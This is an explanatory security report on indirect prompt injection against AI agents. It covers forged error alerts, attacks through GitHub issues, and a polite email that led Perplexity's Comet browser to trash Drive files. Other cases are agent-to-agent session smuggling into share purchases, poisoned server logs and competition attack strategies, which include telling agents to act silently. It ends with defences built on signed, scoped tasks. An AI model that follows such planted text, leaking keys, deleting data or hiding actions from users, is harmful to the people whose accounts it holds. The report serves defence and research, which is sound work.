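An engineer noticed that one alert was 16 hours old and that a web search for the package found nothing, which was odd for a real fault in a live product. He asked his coding agent to look into it. When he showed the agent the recommended command, it called the package a suspicious imitation and told him not to run the command.

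Nutrient's security team then analyzed the package without running it. The package would have printed a reassuring diagnostic report while sending the computer's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and keys, to an outside server. It also checked whether it was running under Claude Code, Cursor or one of several similar tools. The alert carried tags that looked like permissions for an agent, including one that appeared to allow the command. Anyone who can submit a report can write such tags, so a program that reads permissions from the task lets the requester grant them.

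The agent's refusal shows that agents don't always obey these reports. It isn't a fair test of the 85% figure, because the engineer was already suspicious and had pointed out the command to the agent. In Tenet's scenario, a developer asks the agent to fix errors, and the agent comes across the command while doing so.

It is also unclear who sent the alert. The program labelled its traffic as a responsible security scan by Tenet, but Nutrient considers the label fake. OSV's *MAL-2026-5563* (2026), a record of a closely related package that used the same server and label, also treats the label as fake. It lists the package as malicious based on an analysis by Amazon's scanning service.

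The alert reached Nutrient six days before Tenet published its post, so the sender could not have copied the method from it. Either Tenet's own testing reached Nutrient or somebody else was using a very similar technique in the same week.

The program's behaviour fits both explanations. It recorded only the existence and size of files that usually hold passwords, as a researcher measuring exposure might. But it sent the environment variables in full, and those can contain working keys. Tenet's summary calls its testing "controlled", and Nutrient plainly did not expect the alert. A company that ran the program should replace any keys it exposed, whoever the sender was.

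### GitHub issues and pull requests

GitHub, a site where software projects keep their code, lets anyone with an account report a problem with a public project by opening an issue, or propose a change through a pull request. Its automation service, GitHub Actions, can start a job when either arrives. Some projects have added an agent to these jobs to sort issues or review changes. The job may hold keys to the project's code or cloud accounts, so the same program handles both a stranger's text and the project's keys.

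In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed attacks of this kind on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent (SecurityWeek, *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). Guan called the method "Comment and Control" because the attacker's instructions arrive through ordinary GitHub comments and titles.

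According to Guan's own account, which ThreatCluster reposted, the program in the Google case put the issue's title and text into the model's prompt. The agent responded by posting its own Gemini API key on the public issue page, where the attacker could read it. Blocking the agent's access to unknown websites would not have prevented the leak, because the agent posted the key through GitHub, which it had to reach to do its job.

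GitHub had added more protection than the other two vendors. Besides the defences in the model and its prompt, Copilot's program filtered the environment visible to the agent, scanned for secrets and restricted network access. Guan reports bypassing all three layers. Each layer can work as designed and still leave a gap, so an assessment of a similar agent should cover how the vendor tested the layers together.

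All three vendors paid Guan bounties, including $1,337 from Google. According to Claw Times, which cites The Register, none of them issued a CVE or a public advisory. Customers who update automatically may be protected without knowing it, but a team that has pinned its tools to an older version has no obvious reason to update. OffSeq's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* listed no known criminal use of the attacks.

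The same weakness can return after a fix, as it did in Google's repository for Gemini CLI, its open-source coding agent. The security company Aikido found that issues could steer a privileged agent there, and reports that Google fixed the problem within four days. *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026), an account by the security company Pillar, then described another way an attacker could use a public issue to take control of the whole repository. The attacker could then have put malicious code into a tool that many developers install. Pillar gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

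Part of the fault was in Gemini CLI itself. Developers can give it a list of permitted tools and can also switch on a "yolo" mode, in which it acts without asking for approval. SecurityWeek reports that the program ignored the list in yolo mode until version 0.39.1, released on 24 April. The update also stopped the program from automatically trusting its working folder when it ran without a user present. That trust had let it load settings from the folder, which is dangerous if a stranger's proposed change can put files there.

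This time Google did publish an advisory. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37208* explains that Google's GitHub Action uses the latest version of Gemini CLI by default, but that projects which specify a version should upgrade and review their settings. The review is necessary because a list the program used to ignore may contain unnoticed errors.

In August, *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 2026) reported another attack on the Gemini CLI project, which led from a public issue to one of Google's cloud projects. An outsider could start an automated job with permissions normally reserved for the project's maintainers. Google removed the affected jobs and tightened the repository's settings. The three findings concern one well-funded project whose owner also makes the agent, so a smaller team will probably miss some of these paths on its first review.

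Pillar and Aikido described what attackers could have done, but a related case in February 2026 harmed users. Someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool that installed OpenClaw on users' computers. The researcher Adnan Khan had shown that a stranger could open an issue on Cline's public repository, steer the agent that sorted issues, and from there work towards obtaining the keys used to publish releases. Khan believes that the attacker found his test and reused it. Users downloaded the unauthorised version about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it about eight hours later. OpenClaw is not malware, so the damage was mild compared with what an attacker could have done with the same access.

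### An email that passed for housekeeping

A message can do damage through an agent that has no command-line access. In December 2025 the security company Straiker demonstrated an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, which was connected to a user's Gmail and Google Drive. The attacker sent an ordinary-looking email asking the recipient to tidy up a shared drive, partly by deleting certain kinds of files. Later, the user asked the agent to check the inbox and complete any recent organising tasks. The agent treated the email as one of those tasks and moved the user's files to the trash without asking for confirmation.

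Straiker's researcher, Amanda Rousseau, stressed that the email was polite and orderly and did not try to override the agent's instructions. A filter that looks for such attempts would have found little. The user also made the attack easier by asking the agent to complete whatever tasks were in the inbox. This turned the inbox into a task queue that anyone with the address could add to.

The agent had the user's permission to delete files, so checking the account's rights would not have stopped it. Nothing checked whether the person who asked for the deletion was entitled to ask for it. Showing the user a list of the files and asking for confirmation would probably also have stopped the attack, though a user who expects a clean-up might approve a long list without reading it. Google Drive normally keeps files in the trash for 30 days, so an individual has a fair chance of recovering them.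 The risk is greater on a team's shared drive, because people may not notice for weeks that a colleague's agent has removed something.

### A reply that became a request

In each case so far, an outsider started the exchange. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated that an agent can also be attacked when it asks another agent for help. Unit 42 called the attack "agent session smuggling".

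Unit 42 built the demonstration's two agents with Google's Agent Development Kit. They communicated through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different companies exchange messages and remember earlier ones in the same session. The user's financial assistant, which could buy shares, asked a research assistant controlled by the attacker for market news. Before delivering the news, the research assistant sent further messages in the same session, and the financial assistant treated them as part of the task.

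In one test, these messages led the financial assistant to reveal its conversation history, its standing instructions and a description of its tools. In another, they led it to buy shares the user had not asked for. The user would normally see only the final answer, which contained the news they wanted.

Unit 42 does not consider this a flaw in the A2A protocol, because any system in which agents trust each other over several messages could have the same problem. The PEAR tests described earlier assumed that an attacker could alter messages between two honest agents. Here the dishonest agent wrote its own messages under its own name, so encryption and identity checks would have confirmed that they were genuine.

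An inventory of intake routes can easily miss this one, because the research assistant only answers the financial assistant's questions and has no permission to submit tasks to it. The owner should list every outside agent the system consults, along with the most powerful tool available during each conversation. Unit 42 recommends asking the user to confirm sensitive actions through a channel the model does not control, and checking whether the conversation has drifted from the original request. An attentive user would have rejected the purchase at the first check, and it would probably have failed the second, since a request for news doesn't call for a trade.

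### The cases compared

| Case | What the request passed for | Authority used | Most serious result | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentjacking | Sentry's advice on fixing an error | Developer's account | Agents at real companies ran test code | Whether the developer had allowed the command |
| Forged alert at Nutrient | A diagnostic step | Engineer's account | None, because the agent refused | None failed |
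| Guan's GitHub tests | A bug report or proposed change | Keys held by the automated job | Agent published its own key in a test | Whether a stranger's text could direct an agent holding keys |
| Pillar's first Gemini CLI finding | A bug report | The project's automated job | Route to control of the repository | Permitted-tools list, ignored in yolo mode |
| Cline's issue-sorting agent | A bug report | The project's automated job | Unauthorised release reached users | Separation between sorting issues and publishing software |
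| Straiker's email | A request to tidy files | User's Gmail and Drive access | Agent moved files to the trash in a test | Whether the sender could request deletion |
| Session smuggling | Part of a research reply | Financial assistant's trading tool | Unrequested share purchase in a test | User's confirmation of the trade |

In every row, someone had given the agent their authority for a good reason. The results are harder to compare, because a demonstration on a researcher's own account shows that an attack can work, while Tenet's tests on other companies' systems also give some idea of how ordinary configurations behave.

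### Evidence of use by criminals

Of these cases, the Cline release is the clearest example of an unauthorised person harming real users, though Khan's published test makes it hard to know whether the attacker could have found the path alone. The Nutrient alert would be a second attempt if someone other than Tenet sent it. CPO Magazine wrote in June that it was unclear whether criminals had used agentjacking.

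Attackers are also trying to deceive coding agents by other routes. ReversingLabs has followed a campaign called PromptMink, which it links to the North Korean group Famous Chollima. Since October 2025, it has found malicious versions of an npm package that is presented as a data checker but secretly sends information out. It connects the campaign to a code change in an automated trading agent. Anthropic's Claude Opus model co-wrote the change, which gave attackers access to users' cryptocurrency wallets. ReversingLabs believes the attackers designed the packages to deceive coding assistants more effectively than human developers.

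The malicious material in that campaign was in a package registry, so the campaign is weak evidence of how often criminals write to task queues. But it does show that a capable group considers coding agents worth designing attacks for. Such a group could send an error report or a GitHub issue with very little effort.

Counts of exposed companies don't show how many have been attacked. In August, Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reported a follow-up by Tenet, in which a company's own agents reroute its email and web traffic around its firewall. Tenet considers half of the Fortune 500 vulnerable. Like the 2,388 organisations with usable Sentry keys, these are companies that an attacker might reach.

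The small number of confirmed victims is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Nutrient found its alert because an engineer was puzzled by an old error and searched for it. If an agent had run the program during a routine repair, the logs would have recorded a developer's account starting a diagnostic tool, which happens every day in a software company. Nutrient advises other teams to search their records of programs run, network traffic and package downloads for traces of this campaign. It also recommends searching old chat messages and tickets, since colleagues may have copied the alert there, where another agent could read it.

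## Why harmful requests that look routine succeed

The agents in these cases read a suggested diagnostic step, a request to tidy a shared drive and a few bug reports, the kinds of text they handle every day. None of these openly asked an agent to steal anything. Looking routine could help an attacker by making the agent more likely to obey, or by making filters and people less likely to notice. A defender needs to know which effect matters more when deciding how far to rely on filters.

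### What the agent takes on trust

The simplest disguise is to present a harmful step as something the rules require. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to collect negative reviews from a website. Among the reviews, they had planted a notice that was worded as an administrator's policy and required readers to accept terms and conditions. The model accepted them, although it resisted a differently framed injection on a related task.

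A harmful request doesn't need to sound official to succeed. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, explain that a neutral sentence that presents a harmful step as part of debugging can pass for a project requirement. They planted 314 harmful instructions in rule files, which tell a coding assistant how to work on a project, and tested 2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. The researchers did not compare neutral wording with blunter wording, so the figures don't show which works better.

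In both studies the agent relied on a claim of authority. A real administrator could have written the same notice, so to check it the agent would have had to look up the policy somewhere that reviewers could not edit.

A false fault report relies on an explanation that fits the symptoms, as Agentjacking did. An agent investigating a rise in errors finds a record that gives a cause and a repair. The agent can confirm that errors have risen, but the attacker may have caused them.

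Google calls an attack "task injection" when the harmful step is disguised as a necessary part of the user's own task. *RedTeamCUA* (2025), a test suite for agents that operate computers, is built on this idea. According to *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), which reuses the suite, every injection in it tells the agent that it must do the attacker's task before it can do the user's. In the TRAP tests, DeepSeek-R1 was looking for a deadline in an email that contained a planted button. The attack succeeded because the model reasoned that the button would reveal more of the content.

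An agent new to a website often can't tell in advance which steps a job needs. Real sites make people log in, accept terms or expand a message, so an agent that refused every unexpected step would leave many jobs unfinished.

An attacker can also split a harmful action into steps that look ordinary. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a to-do list in which one item asked the agent to update an emergency contact and another asked it to send a deposit to that contact. The agent worked through the list and paid the attacker. Each item was plausible alone, and the agent could have seen the harm only by connecting the two and finding out who had asked for them.

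Even a more capable model can't fully solve this by reading more carefully, because a forged notice can match a genuine one word for word. Careful reading will catch some fakes, since many contain mistakes or turn up in odd places, but it can't confirm that a request is genuine. In its guidance on agent security, Google similarly considers a model's judgement insufficient on its own because models remain open to manipulation, though it also thinks fixed restrictions alone would make agents less useful.

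### False faults in server records

Many companies now use agents to diagnose and repair server faults. These agents read telemetry, the records software keeps of its own activity, such as error logs, counts of failed requests and traces of each request's path. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (2025), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested whether an outsider with no special access could steer such an agent by manipulating its telemetry.

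The attack depends on ordinary record-keeping. When a request to a website fails, the site usually logs part of what the visitor sent, in case engineers need it to find the fault. The researchers' program sent many faulty requests containing a short text that gave a false cause for the errors and recommended a harmful repair. The failures put that text in the logs and raised the error count enough to trigger an alert, which started the agent.

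The researchers ran two kinds of agent, each with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site built for testing. The three types of harmful repair were adding an attacker's software source, returning to a version with known flaws, and weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the agents chose the attacker's repair in about 90% of the 180 trials.

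A trial counted as a success if the agent's answer matched the attacker's repair, even if nobody carried it out. Where an engineer approves each repair, the 90% is a rate of bad proposals, some of which the engineer would reject. But the agents could make bad proposals harder to spot by adding correct details about the system. In one run, the agent added the web server's exact version to the false explanation, although the attacker's text had not mentioned it.

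The attack succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 96% against GPT-4o. It succeeded least often on the hotel site, at 82%, because outsiders could affect only the web addresses recorded in the site's traces, and encoding those addresses garbled the text.

To find out how much the wording mattered, the researchers kept the delivery method and the harmful repair but replaced the false diagnosis with standard prompt-injection phrases. They tried ten phrases three times each on the easiest target, and none worked. The agent recognised the text as malicious in 54% of the runs and ignored it in 43%.

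The false diagnosis may not explain all of this striking difference. Developers train models to resist well-known injection phrases, so the phrases themselves may have put the agent on guard. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* reports a similar problem. Models trained for alignment used the capitalised calls for attention in RedTeamCUA's injections to recognise an attack, so the researchers removed them. Pasquini and colleagues did not report a test of the harmful repair alone, with neither a stock phrase nor a false diagnosis, so their result shows that familiar attack phrases hurt the attacker but not how much the false diagnosis helped.

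RSAC, whose research lab led the study, reports that the disguised attack also evaded three injection detectors almost entirely: Microsoft's PromptShields, Meta's PromptGuard 2 and a research system called DataSentinel. The detectors probably missed it because a false fault report, like Straiker's email, does not try to override the agent's instructions.

Both models are old, and newer ones may resist better. No replication on current models seems to be public, and *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026) still cites the original experiment. The closest later work may be LogJack (2026), which *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mentions as a study of injection through cloud logs.

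### Replacing visitors' text with labels

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text from telemetry before the agent reads it. Before deploying the agent, the defender runs the attack program with a harmless marker in place of the false diagnosis, then searches the telemetry for the marker to find where outsiders can write. For each kind of record, a language model then drafts a pattern that shows which parts came from outside.

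When the agent later asks for telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces those parts with labels such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one username appears in many errors. The program changes only the agent's copy, so engineers can read the original records.

The social network needed 84 patterns, the hotel site 12 and the shop 132. None of the original attacks succeeded with AIOpsShield running, and the researchers found no loss of performance on ordinary faults.

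The protection covers only what the search for the marker finds. A new feature can give outsiders another place to write, so the defender should repeat the search after each significant change to the application. Some records may have too little structure for a pattern to match reliably, and the researchers recommend checking the drafted patterns by hand. AIOpsShield doesn't cover other things the agent reads, such as the output of a malicious tool.

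The method suits server logs because the application writes most of each record, and the visitor supplies only a name or an address, which the agent usually doesn't need. The method would be much less useful for Sentry reports, where a visitor's browser can supply nearly the whole report, or for tickets, where the sender's text is itself the task.

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) proposes a milder version for agents that investigate break-ins. The program would separate the fields the cloud provider filled in from those a client supplied, then shorten the client's text and mark it as data. The agent would still see the text, so this protects less than a label does, but it keeps details an investigator may need. The prototype applies the separation in only one place, so it provides little evidence of how well the idea works.

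### What 272,000 attempts show about disguise

The largest set of figures on attackers' wording comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models across 41 scenarios. For each attempt, a participant wrote text that the agent would read during a job, such as part of an email or a code comment. To succeed, the text had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, give the user a final answer that did not reveal it.

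About 3.2% of attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers then used language models to label the strategies in each attempt.

| Strategy | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the model's own reasoning | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| Inventing an error and a recovery procedure | 14,279 | 3.7% |
| Giving a legitimate-sounding reason | 138,511 | 3.5% |
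| Hiding the request in legitimate content | 103,305 | 3.4% |
| Openly telling the agent to override its rules | 50,086 | 3.4% |
| Impersonating the user or someone in authority | 111,270 | 3.4% |
| Presenting the step as necessary for the user's goal | 41,416 | 3.1% |

On these figures, hiding a request in legitimate content worked no better than openly telling the agent to break its rules. Disguise may still help, though. Nobody assigned the strategies at random, so skilled participants may have preferred some of them or used them against harder models. The average attempt also had about four labels, so many of the open commands may have been inside an otherwise normal email.

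Every harmful action in the scenarios was related to the agent's current job, such as marking an important email as read while sorting the inbox. Even a blunt command was therefore disguised to some extent, because the action was one that an agent might plausibly take. Dziemian and colleagues left it to future work to vary how well the action fitted the job.

The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any filters that normally screen a model's input. This made the competition a cleaner test of the models, but it removed one of the main reasons to disguise an attack. In the most widely reusable attack, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation with special controls. Nearly identical versions worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The attack did not look routine, and a filter or an attentive person would have had a fair chance of spotting it.

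The success rates don't predict how often attacks would succeed at a real company, because participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. An outside attacker usually wouldn't have that information, but could also keep trying. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts on every model, and participants eventually succeeded against even Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

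### Tests that change only the wording

A fairer test keeps the harmful action the same and varies only how the attacker asks for it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) did this in 20 scenarios with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. A plain request succeeded in 5 scenarios, wording that presented the action as helpful to the user in 11, a claim of authority in 12, and an instruction to take on a new role in 15.

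Rashidi compared each of the other wordings with the claim of authority and found no statistically significant difference. The plain request came closest to one (p = 0.054). The new role does differ clearly from the plain request (p ≈ 0.004 on the same kind of test), but an order to take on a new role is hardly routine. The helpful wording is the closest of the four to an ordinary work request, though with so few trials its lead over the plain request could be chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 never carried out the harmful action. It resisted in 11 of the 20 scenarios, and in the other 9 it called no tools, so the attacker's text never reached it. Rashidi tested it only with the claim of authority.

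Other tests suggest that a harmful request is more likely to succeed when it fits the user's task. *Context manipulation attacks* reports tests that inserted steps into Agent-E's stored plans. When the user wanted an opinion, steps matched to the user's task succeeded 94.7% of the time and unmatched steps 70.7%. When the user wanted a fact, the rates were 18.7% and zero. A question with a definite answer seems to leave the agent less room to accept an extra step.

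RedTeamCUA found that attacks written as code worked better in OwnCloud, a document-sharing service, while attacks in ordinary language worked better in RocketChat, a chat service. The paper suggests that this may be because agents expect code in documents and conversation in chat. It also found that agents were somewhat harder to divert when the user gave detailed instructions, which is an easy precaution for anyone who writes tasks for an agent.

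Limited evidence suggests that disguising a harmful request makes a model more likely to obey it. The evidence that disguise helps an attack avoid recognition is stronger, because the false fault reports got past both the models' training and three injection detectors. A filter that checks wording will probably stop crude attempts but miss many careful ones.

Failed attacks can also go unnoticed. For INFUSE, Nguyen and colleagues inserted attacks into 40 long technical jobs, such as debugging and deploying software. Across 19 models, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, yet no model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs. In most of the remaining runs, the agent neither followed the attacker nor refused. An owner who counts refusals to estimate how often people attack the agent would miss nearly all of these attempts.

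### Carefully prepared attacks on newer agents

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of letting an attacker refine an attack before using it. They used DTap, which simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal. An automated attacker tried different wordings and hiding places against a stand-in agent, and people then reviewed the results. This produced 3,876 attack tasks, each with a program that checks whether the harm occurred, for instance whether money left the account.

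Third-party attacks succeeded 55.7% of the time against agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit, the highest rate of any agent tested, and about a quarter of the time against Claude Code, the lowest. These rates are much higher than the competition's, largely because DTap used attacks that had already worked on another agent, while the competition counted every failed draft. DTap's rates are therefore more useful to defenders for estimating the risk from a patient attacker, and the competition's for estimating the risk from a single careless attempt.

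Agents were more easily misled in email, messaging and calendar services than in shopping and payment services, where they often ignored obvious injections. An attacker can get around that caution by putting a harmless-looking step before the payment, as the to-do list did with a change to a contact. In another example, a forged email thread implied that the user had already agreed to share confidential customer data. The agent took this as consent and sent the data out.

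Some agents refused a harmful action only after carrying it out, probably because they had issued several tool calls at once. An agent that refuses in its final message may therefore have already taken the action, so a reviewer should check the record of tool calls.

### Signs for a reviewer

The attacks in these studies share some visible features that also appear in ordinary work. Each feature is therefore a reason to check the request rather than proof of an attack.

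| Sign | Innocent work that shows it | What to look up |
|---|---|---|
| A log entry or error report recommends a repair | Many programs print advice when they fail, such as how to install a missing component | Whether the program or an outsider supplied the advice |
| A repair installs an older version, adds a software source or relaxes a security setting | Engineers undo faulty updates and install software from suppliers' own sites | Known flaws in that version, and the company's approved sources |
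| The agent takes an extra step because a page or file presents it as required | Websites ask visitors to log in or accept terms | Whether the job can be finished without the step |
| Contact or account details change shortly before a payment | A supplier moves to another bank | Who requested the change, using contact details already on file |
| A task includes its own approval | A manager forwards a genuine approval | The original approval, in the system where the manager gave it |
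| The text asks the agent to leave something out of its report | Teams keep routine messages out of summaries | The full record of tool calls |

Some combinations are much stronger evidence than any single row. Programs often print repair advice, but repair advice in the space for a username has almost no innocent explanation. The reviewer has to open the original record to see where the advice appeared, because the agent may present it in its summary as its own diagnosis. Requests for secrecy are also common in attacks. In nearly 120,000 of the competition's attempts, the attacker told the agent to act silently or hide what it had done.

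These signs also appear in many innocent tasks, which limits how they can be used. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a month, five of which are attacks. If one sign appears in four of the attacks and in 3% of the innocent tasks, a reviewer who stops every task with that sign will examine about 304 tasks to find four attacks. Few people would still be reading carefully by the end. Suppose the reviewer instead stops only those tasks with the sign that also involve new permissions, a payment or a new software source. If all four attacks do, but only one in 25 of the innocent matches does, the reviewer will find the same four attacks among about 16 tasks.

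## Verifying who issued a task and what it permits

Wording cannot prove that a request is genuine, so a more reliable method is to attach something to each task that a forger cannot produce and have the agent's program check it before the model reads anything. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this explicit delegation, because whoever hands over authority also creates a concrete record of it, such as a token. Under implicit delegation, the system infers authority from an instruction or its context, as the restart agent does if it treats every ticket on its list as permission to act.

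The program has to make this check because persuasive text can mislead the model. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) applies the principle strictly, so that natural-language instructions are "treated as data, never as authorization", whoever wrote them. A program that accepts only signed permissions would have ignored the false permission tags on Nutrient's forged alert, even if the model had treated them as valid.

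### The parts of a signed task

In a hypothetical example, a company wants its operations agent to restart three servers overnight, after an update. An engineer enters the job in the change-management system, where the company records planned work. That system checks the engineer's login and permission to request restarts, writes the task in fixed fields and signs it.

| Field | Value in the example | What it guards against |
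|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Change-management system | Tasks from unknown sources |
| Person responsible | The engineer's staff number | Work that nobody can trace to a person |
| Recipient | Operations agent | Another agent acting on a copy |
| Action | Restart, once per server | Other kinds of work |
| Targets | reports-1, reports-2, billing-1 | Work on other servers |
| Start and expiry | 02:00 and 03:00 on 13 December | Early or late use |
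| One-use number | A long random number | A second use of the same task |
| Signature | Calculated from all the fields above | Changes to any field |

The change-management system signs the task with a private key that only it holds. The agent's program checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. If anyone alters a single character of the task, the check fails.

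A message authentication code does a similar job to a signature, but with one secret key that both sides share. It is simpler and faster, but anyone who can check a task can also forge one. An attacker who broke into one agent's machine could forge tasks for every other agent that uses the same key, so signatures are usually better when several agents share a queue.

Either method protects only the fields included in the calculation. If the queue stores the expiry time in a separate column and the program reads it from there, anyone who can edit the queue can still postpone it. The program must also refuse unsigned tasks. If it temporarily accepts them from older systems, as teams are often tempted to allow, an attacker can leave the signature off.

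The program records the one-use number when it accepts the task and refuses any later task with the same number. If several copies of the agent take work from one queue, they need a shared record, or each could accept the same task once. The program can delete the number after the task expires, because the time check will then reject any copy of the task.

### Credentials that expire with the task

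The servers check only the agent's key, not the signed task. If that key works on every server in the company, one mistake in the program's checks exposes all of them. The program can instead exchange the accepted task for a temporary credential from a separate service. In the example, this credential permits restarts on the three named servers and expires at 03:00, so the servers enforce the limits too.

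*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that companies often give short-lived agents credentials that outlast them. Developers hand agents permanent keys because that is the quickest way to get a trial working, and the keys then turn up in configuration files and logs. In Guan's test, Google's agent posted its own API key on a public GitHub page. A key that expired ten minutes later would have been much less useful to a thief.

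Many companies already issue temporary credentials through OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read your files. OAuth describes permissions as scopes, such as "files.read". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that such a scope leaves out details such as the purpose of the task, the relevant documents, the permitted recipients and the number of uses. The permission also does not end when the task does. NIST describes an extension called Rich Authorization Requests that allows more detailed permissions. It also describes Transaction Tokens, a specification that aims to carry the context of the original request through a chain of people and agents.

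Short expiry times suit a restart better than a job that runs for days. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, South's paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats such background work as a separate case that needs "durable" delegated authority. One compromise is to renew a short-lived credential at intervals, with the issuing service checking each time that the task is still approved. The agent must not be able to renew it based on a queue entry, because that would restore the weakness in OWASP's maintenance-window scenario.

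### Passing on authority

A task should never carry more authority than its issuer has. Otherwise anyone could gain new rights by writing a task for a more powerful agent, which would make that agent a confused deputy.

Applied strictly, this rule would stop the restart agent from restarting anything for an employee, as would David C's similar rule. The company can avoid that by recording what each person may request separately from what their own login can do. The employee's task can then authorize a restart of the reports server, but not a change to the firewall.

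Muruaga puts the rule in mathematical form. A scope S consists of permitted resources R, permitted types of action A, permitted classes of data D and prohibited combinations of actions X. When one agent delegates to another, the program combines the first agent's scope with the scope of the second agent's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The receiving agent gets only the resources, actions and data that appear in both scopes, and must obey the prohibitions in either. Suppose the operations agent passes its job to a helper whose role allows it to restart or update reports-1, reports-2 and mail-1. For this task, the helper may only restart the two reports servers. If the helper passes the job on, the scope can shrink further but cannot grow. Muruaga's design also sets budgets, for example for irreversible actions, and whatever earlier agents in the chain have used counts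 against each later agent's budget.

Telling which of two scopes is narrower is easy when they are lists of names. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that narrowing authority requires an ordering of scopes by how narrow they are, and that no general ordering exists for every field. Restarting one server is plainly narrower than restarting three. It is much harder to decide whether "tidy the shared drive" is narrower than "manage the team's files", and a program can't do so by comparing lists.

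The calculation also gives no protection if an agent hands over its own credential. *Agentic Security*, a set of OWASP slides (Sotiropoulos, 2026), describes a coding assistant whose powerful GitHub token leaks to a less privileged agent when the assistant hands over a task. An attacker then sends the second agent a request, and that agent uses the token to delete a private repository or make it public. An agent should therefore pass on a narrower task, and the receiving agent should obtain its own credential for it.

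### Four requests in one maintenance window

Suppose an attacker can write to the operations agent's queue but does not have the signing key. The three restarts are due between 02:00 and 03:00.

To extend the maintenance window, the attacker changes the task's expiry time from 03:00 to 05:00. The signature no longer matches, so the program refuses the task, and the change-management system's copy shows that someone altered the expiry field. If the attacker leaves the task alone and persuades the agent to try a restart at 03:20, the program refuses because the task has expired. The temporary credential has also expired, so the servers would refuse even if the program's check failed. The attacker can still prevent the planned maintenance by altering or deleting the task, so the company needs an alert when an approved job does not run.

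Adding a fourth server, payroll-1, to the task's list of targets also breaks the signature. An attacker could instead leave the signed task intact and add a separate note to the queue, saying that payroll-1 needs a restart for the update to work. The model may well find the note convincing. When it writes the tool call, the program compares the server's name with the targets field and refuses. The program must compare every tool call with the task, because checking the task only on arrival would miss the fourth server.

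In a replay attack, the attacker puts an exact copy of the task back in the queue at 02:40, after the agent has finished. The signature, the servers and the time are all correct, but the program refuses the copy because it has already recorded the task's one-use number. Without that number, the attacker could keep restarting the three servers until 03:00. The action field also limits the agent to one restart per server, because the one-use number does not stop it from restarting a server repeatedly during the original task.

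The engineer attaches an error log from reports-1 so that the agent can check whether the update fixed a fault. The log contains text from a website visitor, including a false diagnosis like those that Pasquini and colleagues planted in server records. The program correctly accepts the task, because the engineer issued it for that hour and nobody has used it before. Even if the signature covers the log, it proves only that the engineer attached this log, not that the visitor's text is true.

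The damage then depends on how narrow the task is. If the false diagnosis leads the model to try to install an older version of some software, the program refuses, because the task permits only restarts. But the model could still restart billing-1 in the middle of a payment run, which the task allows. It could also repeat the diagnosis in its report to the engineer, who might believe it and sign a new task for the harmful repair, and that task would pass every check. If the engineer had originally signed something as broad as "fix the reports server", the attacker would not need the second task.

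*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of such designs, distinguishes between information that can influence a decision and information that can authorise it. For example, an agent may look up an approved recipient's address in a trusted directory, but the directory entry cannot approve a new recipient. Origin checks can enforce this limit on authorisation, but they do not reduce the hostile log's influence on choices that the task leaves open, so the company also needs rules on individual commands.

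### Published designs and their costs

Designs for delegated authority differ mainly in where the limits come from and who holds the credentials. The invented company relies on an engineer to fill in the fields. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes a design called PAUTH, which derives the limits from the user's request. In its example, a user asks to transfer a quarter of a Citi balance to Chase. The right amount depends on the balance, so no fixed scope describes it, and an ordinary OAuth permission would allow transfers that the user never asked for. PAUTH permits only what the request requires and leaves no permission in place afterwards.

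This saves work, but it needs a precise request. A system probably could not derive a tight limit from the open-ended request in Straiker's inbox test. With a signed form, someone at least has to choose the targets.

Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, which chooses permissions by comparing their meaning with that of the task. It stores the permissions in tokens called Macaroons. A holder can add restrictions to a Macaroon, but nobody can remove them, so later agents cannot widen the permissions. The initial permissions may still be too broad if a model chose them.

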